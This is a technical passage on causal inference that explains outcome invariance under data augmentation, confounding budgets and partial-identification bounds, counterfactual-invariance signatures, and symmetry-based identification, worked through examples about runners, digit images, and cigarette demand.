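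The worst-case reading suggests a way to choose α without validation data. If gear budgets might later change by up to 3 units for everyone, and the augmentation noise has variance 1, then 1 + 1/α should be 9, so α should be 1/8. This is a sound way to prepare for a known range of gear changes, but it does not protect against changes in training.

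## How can outcome invariance be checked, and what if it holds only roughly?

Augmenting the runners' gear spending makes sense only if gear has no effect on performance. We can't check this from the same records.

### Why the records cannot settle it

Suppose an analyst regresses performance on training and gear, and tests whether gear's coefficient is zero. In the running example the coefficient is 1/3, because gear is correlated with keenness, which isn't recorded. With 100 runners the standard error is about 0.09, so a conventional test rejects the true claim that gear doesn't affect performance. With 10,000 runners the standard error falls to about 0.009, and the test rejects the claim even more firmly.

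The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose expensive gear is heavy and slows people down:

Y = X1 − (1/3)·X2 + C + NY

Confounding still adds 1/3 to each coefficient, so the regression coefficients are now 4/3 for training and 0 for gear. Gear passes the test even though it affects performance.

Prediction error is no better a guide to whether gear should be dropped from the regression. Dropping it raises the error in the first world, even though that is the correct choice there, and leaves the error unchanged in the second, where gear should be kept.

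For any function h, we can define U as Y − h(X). The equation Y = h(X) + U then fits every record exactly, whether or not h is invariant. The data therefore cannot rule out any h unless the analyst limits how strongly U can depend on X. Accordingly, Akbar and colleagues (2026) describe invariance as the "only untestable requirement" for one of their main theorems. The domain classifier that Ilse and colleagues used also doesn't show which augmentations leave the outcome unchanged, only which ones hide the domain.

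### Laws, measurement design and small experiments

Support for the assumption therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as physical law. For the optical device, where a screen shines on a light sensor, Akbar and colleagues argue that turning the image does not change the amount of light. This is exactly true only if the sensor receives light equally from the four corner pixels, and equally from the four pixels between them. If the sensor sits nearer one corner, moving a bright pixel there will raise the voltage. Akbar and colleagues conjecture in a footnote to their 2025 paper that invariance may not hold exactly in practice.

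Economic theory supplies another symmetry, which the 2026 paper applies to cigarette sales in US states. If all prices and incomes double, people can afford what they could before, so demand should stay the same. Suppose the logarithm of sales is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the state's cigarette price, the cheapest neighbouring state's price, income and the general price level. The symmetry then requires the four weights to add up to zero. The symmetry may hold only roughly, for instance if smokers take time to notice that their pay has risen along with prices.

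The way people measure the outcome can also guarantee invariance. If examiners grade essays with the names removed, changing the name on an essay cannot change its grade. This is a stronger argument than saying names shouldn't matter, because it depends on what the examiners could see, not on how fair they are.

A small experiment can test the assumption directly. Suppose the running club changes each runner's gear budget by a random amount with variance 1, then estimates gear's effect, adjusting for each runner's training and usual spending. With n runners, the standard error of that estimate is √(4/(3n)). If the estimate is near zero, about 50 runners are enough to rule out effects larger than 1/3 in either direction with 95% confidence, and about 500 are enough to rule out effects larger than 0.1.

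No experiment can show that the effect is exactly zero, and this one measures only the average effect, which can be zero even when the effects on individuals are large, as the example of the two training plans showed. The experiment is also worth doing only if gear is easier to vary than training. If the club could randomise training, it could estimate its effect directly and would not need augmentation.

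### Asking people to relabel transformed examples

With images and text, the simplest experiment is often to show people the transformed examples and ask them for the label again. This tests the outcome itself if the original label was also a person's judgement of the example. But if the label is a biopsy result, blurring the scan cannot change it, so relabelling shows only whether a radiologist can still see the disease.

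Software does not check outcome invariance. The library described in *AlbumentationsX* (Iglovikov, 2026) applies the same random crop to an image and to any outlines drawn on it, so that they stay aligned, but it leaves users to decide whether the crop keeps the label correct.

Light edits to text seem very safe. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, extra spaces, padding and paraphrases. It counted an edit as safe if it left the correct answer unchanged and removed nothing needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 examples of each type of edit on each benchmark, and three experts checked samples of the riskiest edits, such as merged words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

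More aggressive edits are less safe. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) used a search to find text that would confuse language models when added to questions, and students then checked 200 questions from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Meaning changed | Correct answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 13.0% | 9.0% |

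The edits preserved a question's answer more often than its meaning. Outcome invariance is the less demanding condition, because an edit can change the meaning without changing the answer. The share of answers changed ranged from 1% to 9% across datasets, so a figure from one task is a poor guide to another.

Checking every paraphrase by hand is slow, and automatic checks make mistakes. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an automatic test of whether two questions had the same meaning matched human judgements on 92.4% of paraphrases of school maths problems and 98.0% of paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions. Human annotators also disagree with each other. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), their agreement on sentences switched between active and passive voice was 0.51 when one model did the rewriting and 0.33 when another did, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

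Giving validators precise instructions may help. Those in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) had a list of changes that always count as altering the meaning, including a flipped negation, a different number, a missing name, and a swapped subject and object.

Direct counts are harder to find for ordinary image augmentations such as crops and flips, but the sizes of crops and objects give some idea of the risk. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) reports that random crops ordinarily cover between 8% and 100% of an image. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that boxes drawn around objects in ImageNet, a large photo collection, cover 33% of the image on average. If the image, object and crop are all square, a random crop covering 8% of the image always includes part of an object that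 covers 33% and sits in the centre, but it completely misses an object of the same size in a corner 36% of the time.

Generated images can lose features as well. For *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation* (2025), annotators looked for features typical of a species and found them in 84% of generated images, compared with 93% of real photographs. Because some real photographs also lacked these features, the 16% shortfall in generated images should not all be attributed to the generator. The gap between generated and real images is also uncertain, since annotators checked only 100 image-feature pairs of each kind.

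The distribution of label errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a radiologist calls 50 of 100 scans malignant, and cropping removes the tumour from five of them. Only 5% of the labels are now wrong, but all the errors are false "malignant" labels, and they affect 9% of the images with no visible tumour. Blurring could do similar harm. In *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025), blur and changes in brightness and contrast lowered performance, while flips and rotations raised it slightly. The researchers suspect that blur makes cancerous growths look benign by smoothing their edges.

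However, better performance does not show that a transformation is outcome-invariant, meaning that the labels still hold. In the ultrasound study, cropping was the most useful transformation for two tasks that depend on finding a particular object, even though some crops left the object out. The crops were used for pretraining without labels, where seeing parts of objects may help a model learn shapes and textures.

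One can also make a label less certain instead of keeping it unchanged or discarding the example. The method in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) lowers the confidence in a label as the transformation gets stronger, based partly on data about human vision. It helped when one type of transformation dominated, but not when many were combined.

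### An invariant outcome does not make an invariant predictor

Outcome invariance is a fact about the world, and a trained model's predictions may not be invariant in the same way. In the running example, performance does not depend on gear, but the regression predictor's output does. Conversely, the output of a model that gives the same answer to every input does not depend on gear, even if gear affects performance.

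The edits to the benchmark questions almost never changed the correct answers, but the worst type of word-level edit lowered the accuracy of two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, by 6.5 and 9.3 percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues only had to run the models on both versions of the questions to measure this drop.

Checking is harder when the nuisance is something like a reviewer's attitude, which nobody can change without rewriting the text. Let Z be the nuisance, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if Z had been z. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor h *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

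h(X(z)) = h(X(z')) for all values z and z'

Testing outcome invariance requires the true counterfactual inputs, because a model can pass a test on approximate ones without being invariant. For example, if some reviewers are sarcastic, as Mouli and colleagues imagine, a model could pass on every edited pair and still respond differently to the neutral reviews that the editors never wrote.

### Signatures in ordinary data

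Veitch and colleagues therefore look for conditions, which they call *signatures*, that every counterfactually invariant predictor must meet. These can be tested on ordinary data if Z was recorded. An invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that Z does not affect, and the causal graph determines how that part relates to Z.

| How the data arose | Predictions must be independent of Z |
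|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Among cases with the same label |
| The input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Z and the label | Overall |
| The input causes the label, and the way cases entered the dataset links Z and the label | Among cases with the same label |

The third row also requires the association between Z and the label to be *purely spurious*. This means that, once Z is known, the part of the input that Z does not affect contains everything useful for predicting the label.

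Selection can make an invariant model's predictions correlate with sentiment. Suppose half of all product reviews are informative, half are positive, and the two are unrelated. Readers find exactly the informative ones helpful. A website keeps a review if it is positive or helpful, so it deletes only the negative, uninformative ones. A model that uses only informativeness to predict helpfulness is invariant to sentiment. But on the website, it predicts that all the negative reviews are helpful and only half the positive ones are. An analyst who tested whether predictions were independent of sentiment across all the website's reviews would wrongly reject the model, even though its predictions don't vary with sentiment among reviews with the same helpfulness label.

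The causal graph has to be right in other ways too. The signatures assume that nothing outside the graph influences both Z and the rest of the input, but in the running example keenness drives both gear and training. The true outcome function, x1, is therefore correlated with gear and fails the test in the second row. Among linear predictors that pass it, the one that best fits the records is

h(x1, x2) = (4/3)·x1 − (2/3)·x2

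If the variables are normally distributed, its predictions are fully independent of gear. But giving a runner one more unit of gear lowers her prediction by 2/3, twice the change under ordinary regression. Its causal excess risk is 2/3, the same as for ordinary regression.

Even with the right graph, a signature compares distributions, while counterfactual invariance concerns individual cases. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how much the two can differ. Suppose Z has two values and a model outputs yes for half of the inputs under each. The data look the same whether switching Z would change none of the model's answers or all of them, half from yes to no and half from no to yes, as with the XOR coins earlier.

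They prove that, for yes-or-no predictions, no set of independence conditions puts a lower limit on the share of predictions that would stay the same if Z changed. The rate of yes predictions does set a limit. If the model predicts yes for 90% of inputs under each value of Z, at least 80% of its predictions must stay the same, because every switch involves a no and only 10% of predictions are noes under each value. If it predicts yes for half of inputs under each value, the limit is zero.

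The signatures may still be useful in practice, as in the earlier experiments, where the suitable penalty made models more robust. A model that fails the right signature cannot be counterfactually invariant, but passing does not prove that a model is.

Exact invariance may also be too strict a requirement. Fawkes and Evans prove that, if all variables take finitely many values, then in almost every causal model a predictor is invariant only if it uses no variable affected by Z. For example, if a reviewer's mood (Z) affects every feature of a review, an invariant predictor usually has to ignore the review.

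There are exceptions. If Z adds either 0 or 2 to a number, it never changes whether the number is odd or even, but this invariance disappears if Z occasionally adds 1. "Almost every" here refers to all mathematically possible models, and a physical law or deliberate design may well produce one of the exceptions. Without such a reason, approximate invariance is the more plausible assumption.

### When gear matters a little

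In 2025, Akbar and colleagues left approximate invariance to future work. Their 2026 paper defines it with a tolerance ε. The outcome function f is approximately invariant if

|f(gx) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every treatment x and transformation g

Suppose one unit of gear changes performance by d:

Y = X1 + d·X2 + C + NY

If the augmentation changes gear by at most 2 units, the smallest valid tolerance ε is 2·|d|. Normally distributed changes have no upper limit, so no finite ε covers all of them. Akbar and colleagues set ε to the 95th percentile of the changes in f in their experiments on violated symmetries.

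Now add random noise G to gear and keep the old label. Writing X2' for X2 + G, the equation becomes

Y = X1 + d·X2' + C − d·G + NY

The label does not include the effect of the extra gear, so the term −d·G must correct for this. G also raises X2', so the analyst has made G a new hidden confounder. In general, the new term is f(X) − f(GX), which is zero only when the invariance is exact.

How much violation is tolerable? Consider the extreme case of unlimited noise, where the gear coefficient falls to 0.

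1. Training is now the only usable input. Its covariance with performance is 3 + d and its variance is 2, so its coefficient is (3 + d)/2.
2. The true coefficients are 1 and d, so the errors in the two coefficients are (1 + d)/2 for training and −d for gear.
3. Each input has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The causal excess risk is therefore 2·((1 + d)/2)² + 2·d² − d·(1 + d), which simplifies to 1/2 + 1.5·d².

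Ordinary regression overstates both coefficients by 1/3 whatever d is, so its excess risk stays at 2/3. Unlimited noise does better only if 1.5·d² is less than 1/6, so d must lie between −1/3 and 1/3.

Assuming invariance gives a lower excess risk than regression when |d| is below 1/3, which is the size of regression's bias on gear. If we fix the gear coefficient at any value b2 and fit the training coefficient to the records, the excess risk is 1/2 + 1.5·(b2 − d)². Regression sets b2 too high by 1/3, while assuming invariance sets it wrong by |d|. Assuming a false symmetry can therefore still reduce the risk, if the error it introduces is smaller than the error in the confounded estimate it replaces.

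Moderate noise is more forgiving. With noise of variance v, the error in the gear coefficient is (1 − 2·v·d)/(3 + 2·v), which gives these excess risks:

| True effect of gear, d | Ordinary regression | Noise variance 1 | Unlimited noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 2.00 |

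Augmentation shrinks the gear coefficient from d + 1/3 towards 0. If d is positive, the best noise variance is 1/(2·d), where the coefficient passes its true value. If d is below −1/3, regression without augmentation already gives a coefficient that is too close to 0, and any noise increases the error.

This changes the advice about IV-like regression, because lowering its parameter α has the same effect as adding noise. Both reduce the excess risk when the symmetry is exact but can increase it when gear has even a small benefit. The best α depends on d, which an analyst cannot determine from the records. An analyst who can only bound the violation by ε can instead report a range of possible effects and widen it by ε, as Akbar and colleagues propose.

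## What can invariance establish when the effect cannot be identified?

Suppose half of a group of patients took a drug, and 60% of those who took it recovered. If everyone had taken it, the recovery rate would have been at least 30%, because the recorded recoveries already make up 30% of the group, and at most 80%, if all the other patients would have recovered too. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. They hold regardless of why some patients took the drug and others didn't, and recruiting more patients would not narrow them.

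Deriving such bounds is called *partial identification*. Narrower bounds need further assumptions, which Akbar and colleagues (2026) propose drawing from known symmetries. They chose bounds over single estimates partly because augmentation can move an estimate away from the outcome function f, depending on the direction of an unobserved bias.

### A budget for confounding

Their main model writes the outcome as f(X) + U + noise, where U is the hidden confounder's contribution. The analyst limits the confounding with two numbers:

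- γx is the largest share of the variance in U that the treatment may explain.
- γy is the largest share of the remaining variance in U that the outcome may explain once the treatment is known.

Together they give a *confounding budget*, γ = γx·γy/(1 − γx). Let r be the regression predictor and σ² its average squared error on the records. Akbar and colleagues prove that the functions compatible with both the records and the budget are those that predict the right average outcome and satisfy

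Var(h(X) − r(X)) ≤ σ²·γ

This set is a ball of radius σ·√γ around the regression predictor, where the distance between two functions is the standard deviation of the difference between their predictions.

In the runners example, U is keenness, with variance 1. Training and gear explain 2/3 of that variance, leaving 1/3. If the variables are normally distributed, also knowing a runner's performance reduces the remaining variance to 1/4, so performance explains a quarter of what was left. The true budget is therefore (2/3 × 1/4)/(1/3) = 1/2. Since σ² is 4/3, the squared radius is 2/3, which equals the causal excess risk of regression, so the true f lies on the edge of the ball.

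With this budget, the training coefficient can be anywhere from 2/3 to 2, and the gear coefficient anywhere from −1/3 to 1. We can therefore tell from the records that training helps, but not whether gear helps or harms. The conclusion about training holds for any budget below 2.

Nobody can calculate the true budget without measuring keenness, so an analyst picks a budget by judgement, perhaps by comparing the hidden confounder with a measured variable, and then checks how much the conclusions depend on it. Economists and statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*.

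### Two ways to add the symmetry

The direct way is to add a constraint on the admissible functions:

E[(h(X) − h(GX))²] ≤ ε²

Here G is the random transformation, and ε is 0 if the symmetry is exact. For the runners, the constraint forces the gear coefficient to 0, and the training coefficient must then lie between 1 and 2.

The analyst can either add a constraint to the program that computes the bounds or leave the program unchanged and give it augmented data. If the program accepts instrumental variables, the analyst can also supply G as one, which rules out functions whose average prediction changes with the transformation.

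For the runners, with gear noise of variance 1 and a budget of 1/2, the bounds are:

| Method | Training coefficient | Gear coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | 0.67 to 2.00 | −0.33 to 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.75 to 2.05 | −0.33 to 0.73 |
| Augmentation with instrument | 0.95 to 2.05 | 0 |
| Constraint | 1.00 to 2.00 | 0 |

Akbar and colleagues prove that the same order holds more generally when the symmetry is exact and the transformations are drawn uniformly from a complete set, such as all rotations. The constraint then gives the narrowest bounds, followed by augmentation with the instrument. Augmentation has the advantage of working with software the analyst cannot modify.

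### Why the bounds still contain the truth

Augmentation changes the data that the program sees, so one might worry that the new bounds will miss f. If f is invariant, they contain it whenever the original bounds did:

1. The same f describes the augmented data, because f(GX) = f(X).
2. Augmentation cannot strengthen the confounding, so the gap between regression and f cannot grow. For the runners, the squared gap falls from 0.67 to 0.60, where each figure is an average over the treatments used for fitting.
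3. Transformed treatments predict the outcome no better than the originals, so σ² cannot fall. It rises from 1.33 to 1.40, and with a budget of 1/2 the squared radius rises from 0.67 to 0.70.

The truth was on the edge of the original ball and is inside the new one. Augmentation can also compensate for a budget that was slightly too small. With a budget of 0.45, the squared radius before augmentation is 0.60, which is too small for a gap of 0.67. After augmentation, it is 0.63, which is enough for a gap of 0.60.

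This holds whatever the direction of the bias, but it requires a model class that contains f and a budget that is at least roughly right. If the real confounding is far larger than the budget allows, the bounds will not contain f, with or without augmentation.

### When they become narrower

Invariance keeps the bounds valid but doesn't guarantee that they shrink. For a model with k free coefficients apart from the intercept, Akbar and colleagues give this measure:

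Ω = ρ · (V + M)/k

The first factor, ρ, is the regression's squared error after augmentation divided by its squared error before. V is the sum, over k uncorrelated directions, of the original variance divided by the augmented variance. M is a penalty for any shift in the average treatment. Augmentation multiplies the squared width of the bounds on f(x), averaged over the original treatments, by exactly Ω.

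For the runners, ρ is 1.05. One direction is training, which the noise does not change, so its ratio is 1. The other is the part of gear spending that training does not predict. The noise raises its variance from 1.5 to 2.5, so its ratio is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The noise doesn't shift the average, so M is 0. Then Ω = 1.05 × (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.84, so the average squared width falls by 16%.

An analyst can calculate all of this from the data before trusting any result, and may find that the bounds are wide. Suppose the augmentation divides everyone's gear spending by ten. Performance still doesn't depend on gear, so the bounds remain valid, but Ω is 64. The gear coefficient could be anything from −3.3 to 10, because gear spending hardly varies in the transformed data.

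Ω is an average, so some bounds can widen even when Ω is below 1. In the runners table, the upper limit for training rose from 2.00 to 2.05. An analyst can prevent this by keeping only the overlap between the new bounds and the original ones.

### Padding for an imperfect symmetry

If the symmetry holds only roughly, the new bounds may not contain f. The 2026 paper's remedy is to widen each interval for f(x) by ε at both ends, where ε is the most that a transformation could change f.

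This works because, at each transformed treatment x, the solver's bounds contain the average of f over the original treatments that could have become x. Each value in that average is within ε of f(x), so the average is too. Widening the bounds by ε on each side therefore ensures that they contain f(x).

Suppose the augmentation raises or lowers each runner's gear budget by one unit, and the analyst believes that a unit of gear changes performance by at most 0.2. What would be the mean performance of runners with average training if someone gave them three units more gear than average?

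| Step | Bounds on average performance |
|---|---|
| Original bounds | −1.00 to 3.00 |
| After augmentation | −0.99 to 2.19 |
| Widened by 0.2 | −1.19 to 2.39 |
| Overlap with original | −1.00 to 2.39 |

The overlap is never wider than the original bounds, even if the augmentation is poorly chosen. But it contains f only if the original bounds do, so by taking the overlap we can no longer correct for a budget that was too small.

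Padding also lets an analyst try many values of ε after running the solver once, whereas the constraint needs a new run for each value. When the transformation serves as an instrument, however, an imperfect symmetry makes the instrument invalid. Padding is then guaranteed to be enough only if the solver already allows some violation of the instrumental-variable conditions. Otherwise the analyst also has to raise that allowance.

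### Digits tinted by a hidden coin

In do-MNIST, the 2026 version of the coloured digits, the hidden variable is a coin toss. Each image is red or blue, and its colour matches the coin 75% of the time. With probability 0.6, the label records whether the digit is at least 5, and otherwise it matches the coin. The outcome function is therefore 0.8 for high digits and 0.2 for low ones, whatever their colour. A regression that fitted the observational data perfectly would be 0.1 too high for every red image and 0.1 too low for every blue one.

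Akbar and colleagues augmented the images by shifting and rotating them slightly and changing their contrast, saturation and hue. They then computed bounds with CopSens, an existing program. The table gives averages for 2,000 test images over ten runs. Coverage is the share of images whose bounds contained f, and worst-case error is the squared distance from f to the farther end of the bounds.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Worst-case error |
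|---|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | 0.993 | 0.692 | 0.293 |
| Augmentation | 0.989 | 0.560 (−19%) | 0.191 (−35%) |
| Augmentation with instrument | 0.980 | 0.491 (−29%) | 0.155 (−47%) |

Even the narrowest bounds cover about half of the scale from 0 to 1, so they give only a rough idea of f for any single image. The share of images whose bounds miss f also nearly triples, from 0.7% to 2%. Akbar and colleagues attribute this to finite samples and a model class that cannot represent f exactly.

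They also used the known f to set the confounding budget, choosing the smallest one at which the original bounds covered f for 99.5% of 10,000 images. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but a real analyst would not know f and would probably choose a larger budget, which gives wider bounds.

No function satisfied the constraint here. CopSens adjusts only the last layer of a trained neural network, and the earlier layers respond to colour and tilt, so no choice of last-layer weights could make the predictions nearly invariant. On the optical device the constraint was usable, and the symmetry sometimes cut the width or the worst-case error by a factor of about ten.

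### Cigarettes from across the state line

Akbar and colleagues studied how cigarette sales respond to a state's own cigarette price and to the price in its cheapest neighbour, using annual data from 1970 to 2019 for 48 US states and the District of Columbia. Both prices may share hidden causes with sales. The researchers assumed that income and the general price level were free of confounding, and used the state's cigarette tax as an instrument that might be slightly invalid.

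As described earlier, demand should stay the same if all prices and incomes double, which requires the four weights in the demand equation to add up to zero. This helps because it ties the uncertain weights to the better-known ones. Suppose the weights for income and the general price level were known to be 0.5 and 0.2. The two cigarette prices would then need weights that add up to −0.7. If the weight for the state's own price were between −1.2 and −0.8, the weight for the neighbour's price would have to be between 0.1 and 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

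The researchers based their confounding budget on a variable they had left out of the model, the previous year's sales, which capture addiction. A hidden confounder comparable to that variable corresponds to a budget of 0.31, and they tried values from 0.15 to 0.45. With the symmetry imposed, the effect of the neighbouring state's price was clearly positive unless the tax was a badly flawed instrument. Higher prices in one state therefore seem to raise sales in its neighbour, which suggests that smokers cross state lines to buy cheaper cigarettes.

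This example shows that a symmetry can determine the sign of an effect, which may be enough for a decision about taxes. The example can't show that the bounds are right, because nobody knows the true effects.

### Breaking the symmetry on purpose

Akbar and colleagues also tested cases where f is known, including a semi-synthetic version of the cigarette data with simulated sales. They added transformations that change the outcome and strengthened them until the 95th percentile of the change in f equalled σ·√γ, the largest typical bias that the confounding budget allows. They then varied ε.

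Padding restored coverage once ε reached that percentile, and taking the overlap kept the bounds no wider than the originals. For the cigarette data, the constraint combined with the tax instrument still gave an improvement at the correct ε. The researchers call a violation of that size abnormally large for a demand system.

In the simulation and on the optical device, they report that the bounds still improved on the original bounds when ε was 16 times too large. The simulation result is hard to reconcile with the theory. The simulation has 32 inputs, so the formula for the ball implies that the original bounds typically extend about √32, or 5.7, times σ·√γ on each side of their centre. A pad of 16 times σ·√γ should therefore cut almost nothing from them. The results at the correct ε are easier to explain and more relevant to practice.

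Another test varied the number of transformed copies per row. Extra copies helped modestly in the simulation and made no visible difference for cigarettes. As in the 2025 experiments, the main experiments kept the dataset at its original size.

### When one city is enough

Other researchers use symmetry in settings where they can identify the effect exactly. They assume that the causal mechanism is symmetric, because symmetry in the data does not guarantee it. *Symmetric observations without symmetric causal explanations* (2025) considers three observed variables arranged in a triangle, with a hidden cause for each pair. Some distributions stay the same when the variables are swapped, but no model with three identical hidden causes can produce them.

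*Geometric Causal Models* (Weinstein and Blei, 2026) studies data whose units affect one another. For example, planting trees on one street also cools nearby streets. A city is then a single connected observation, so a standard method that needs many independent units has only one.

They also assume that the mechanisms stay the same under a *group* of transformations, meaning a set of reversible changes that one can combine. Heat follows the same physics everywhere in the city, so moving all the trees one block east would move the pattern of cooling one block east too. Outcome invariance would instead require the temperature at each spot to stay the same when the trees moved.

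The main result is that such a symmetry can make causal effects identifiable despite the dependence between units. The proof uses *ergodic theory*, which describes when an average over many places in one large system approaches the average over many independent systems. The proof also requires the group to be *amenable*, which roughly means that one can study ever larger regions whose edges become a negligible share of the whole. In a square of 100 by 100 blocks, about 4% of the blocks are on the edge, and in a square of 1,000 by 1,000, about 0.4% are. In an endlessly branching tree, however, the edge remains a large part of the region.

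If the data form a sequence and the symmetry is that their order does not matter, the framework reduces to ordinary causal models with independent units. Weinstein and Blei also build a model with the symmetries of DNA. Its two strands carry the same information in opposite directions, so AAC on one strand is GTT on the other. They estimate the effects of genetic variants by combining a model of outcomes with a model of propensities, and illustrate the method on partly simulated data.

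Repeating a comparison in different places does not by itself remove hidden confounding. If wealthy districts plant more trees and also have cooler buildings, and nobody records wealth, the same bias will appear in every part of the city.

### Transferring a mechanism to a new question

In *Symmetries and Causality*, Rabel and Runge (2026) extend the idea to combinations of different datasets. One of their examples is a factory that repeats three production steps and plans to replace one of them. The task is to predict the output after four rounds with the new step in place, using a long record of the existing process and separate test results for the new step.

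They define a mechanism as a probabilistic rule that produces a variable from its causes, together with the places or times where the rule applies and a group of moves between them. Exactly one move must lead from any one of these places or times to any other, and the causes must move along with the variable. In the factory, the group for a step that happens at times 2, 5, 8 and so on consists of shifts by multiples of three. Each shift provides another observation of the same rule.

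Their first main theorem shows that some mechanisms can be learned individually from data, but others only as a confounded bundle. The second shows how to answer a causal question by combining what was learned from the data with any mechanisms known in advance, such as an intervention. It also makes a crucial assumption that the question involves the same mechanisms as the data. For instance, the factory's new step must behave on the production line as it did in testing.

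For independent records, the approach matches the standard identification results and is complete, so it finds an answer whenever the assumed causal structure permits one. It cannot identify the effect of training from the runners' records because keenness confounds the relationships among training, gear and performance. Treating the runners as interchangeable lets an analyst learn the joint distribution of the three variables, but it does not remove this confounding.

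### Rules for changing the outcome

*Causal Inference with Cocycles* (Dance and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) studies rules for how the outcome should change with the treatment. For the tomato plants, increasing the fertiliser from one dose to three adds 4 kilos to the yield under the additive equation and multiplies the yield by 10/6 under the multiplicative one.

Such a rule is a *cocycle* if it stays consistent over successive changes. Going from one dose to two and then to three must have the same effect as going straight to three. If c(φ, x) is the rule for the outcome when a change φ is applied to treatment x, the condition is

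c(φ1φ2, x) = c(φ1, φ2x) · c(φ2, x)

The right-hand side applies the rule for φ2 first and then the rule for φ1 at the new treatment. Both tomato rules satisfy the equation, since 2 + 2 = 4 and 8/6 × 10/8 = 10/6. Outcome invariance is the special case where every rule leaves the outcome unchanged.

The extra assumption is that the rule converts the whole distribution of outcomes at x into the distribution at φx, and that the rules for different variables are compatible. Dance and Bloem-Reddy's first main theorem is that applying such cocycles to the recorded units produces a sample from the distribution under the intervention, provided all variables downstream of the intervention have them. The sample can have the right distribution even if the results for individual units are wrong. Recovering each unit's own counterfactual requires stronger causal assumptions and an essentially unique cocycle.

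An analyst can use a cocycle without modelling the noise. For example, adding 4 kilos is right whether the yields follow a normal distribution or one with many extreme values. In simulations, estimators based on cocycles were robust to wrong assumptions about the noise. The researchers also used them to study how eligibility for a 401(k) pension plan affects savings.

Suitable cocycles generally exist for continuous outcomes. When the outcome is a single number, one choice is to keep each unit's rank, as in the earlier assumption about noise. A suitable cocycle may not exist for yes-or-no outcomes. If half of patients recover without a drug and 70% recover with it, no fixed rule for relabelling "recovered" and "ill" can turn the first group into the second, because any such rule gives a recovery rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025)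 handles this by allowing random counterfactuals, so that some patients who stayed ill would have recovered with the drug and others would not.

Cocycles can also help with hidden confounders if the analyst has measured other variables that make adjustment possible. The runners' records contain no such variables, so a rule fitted to those records would have the same bias as ordinary regression.
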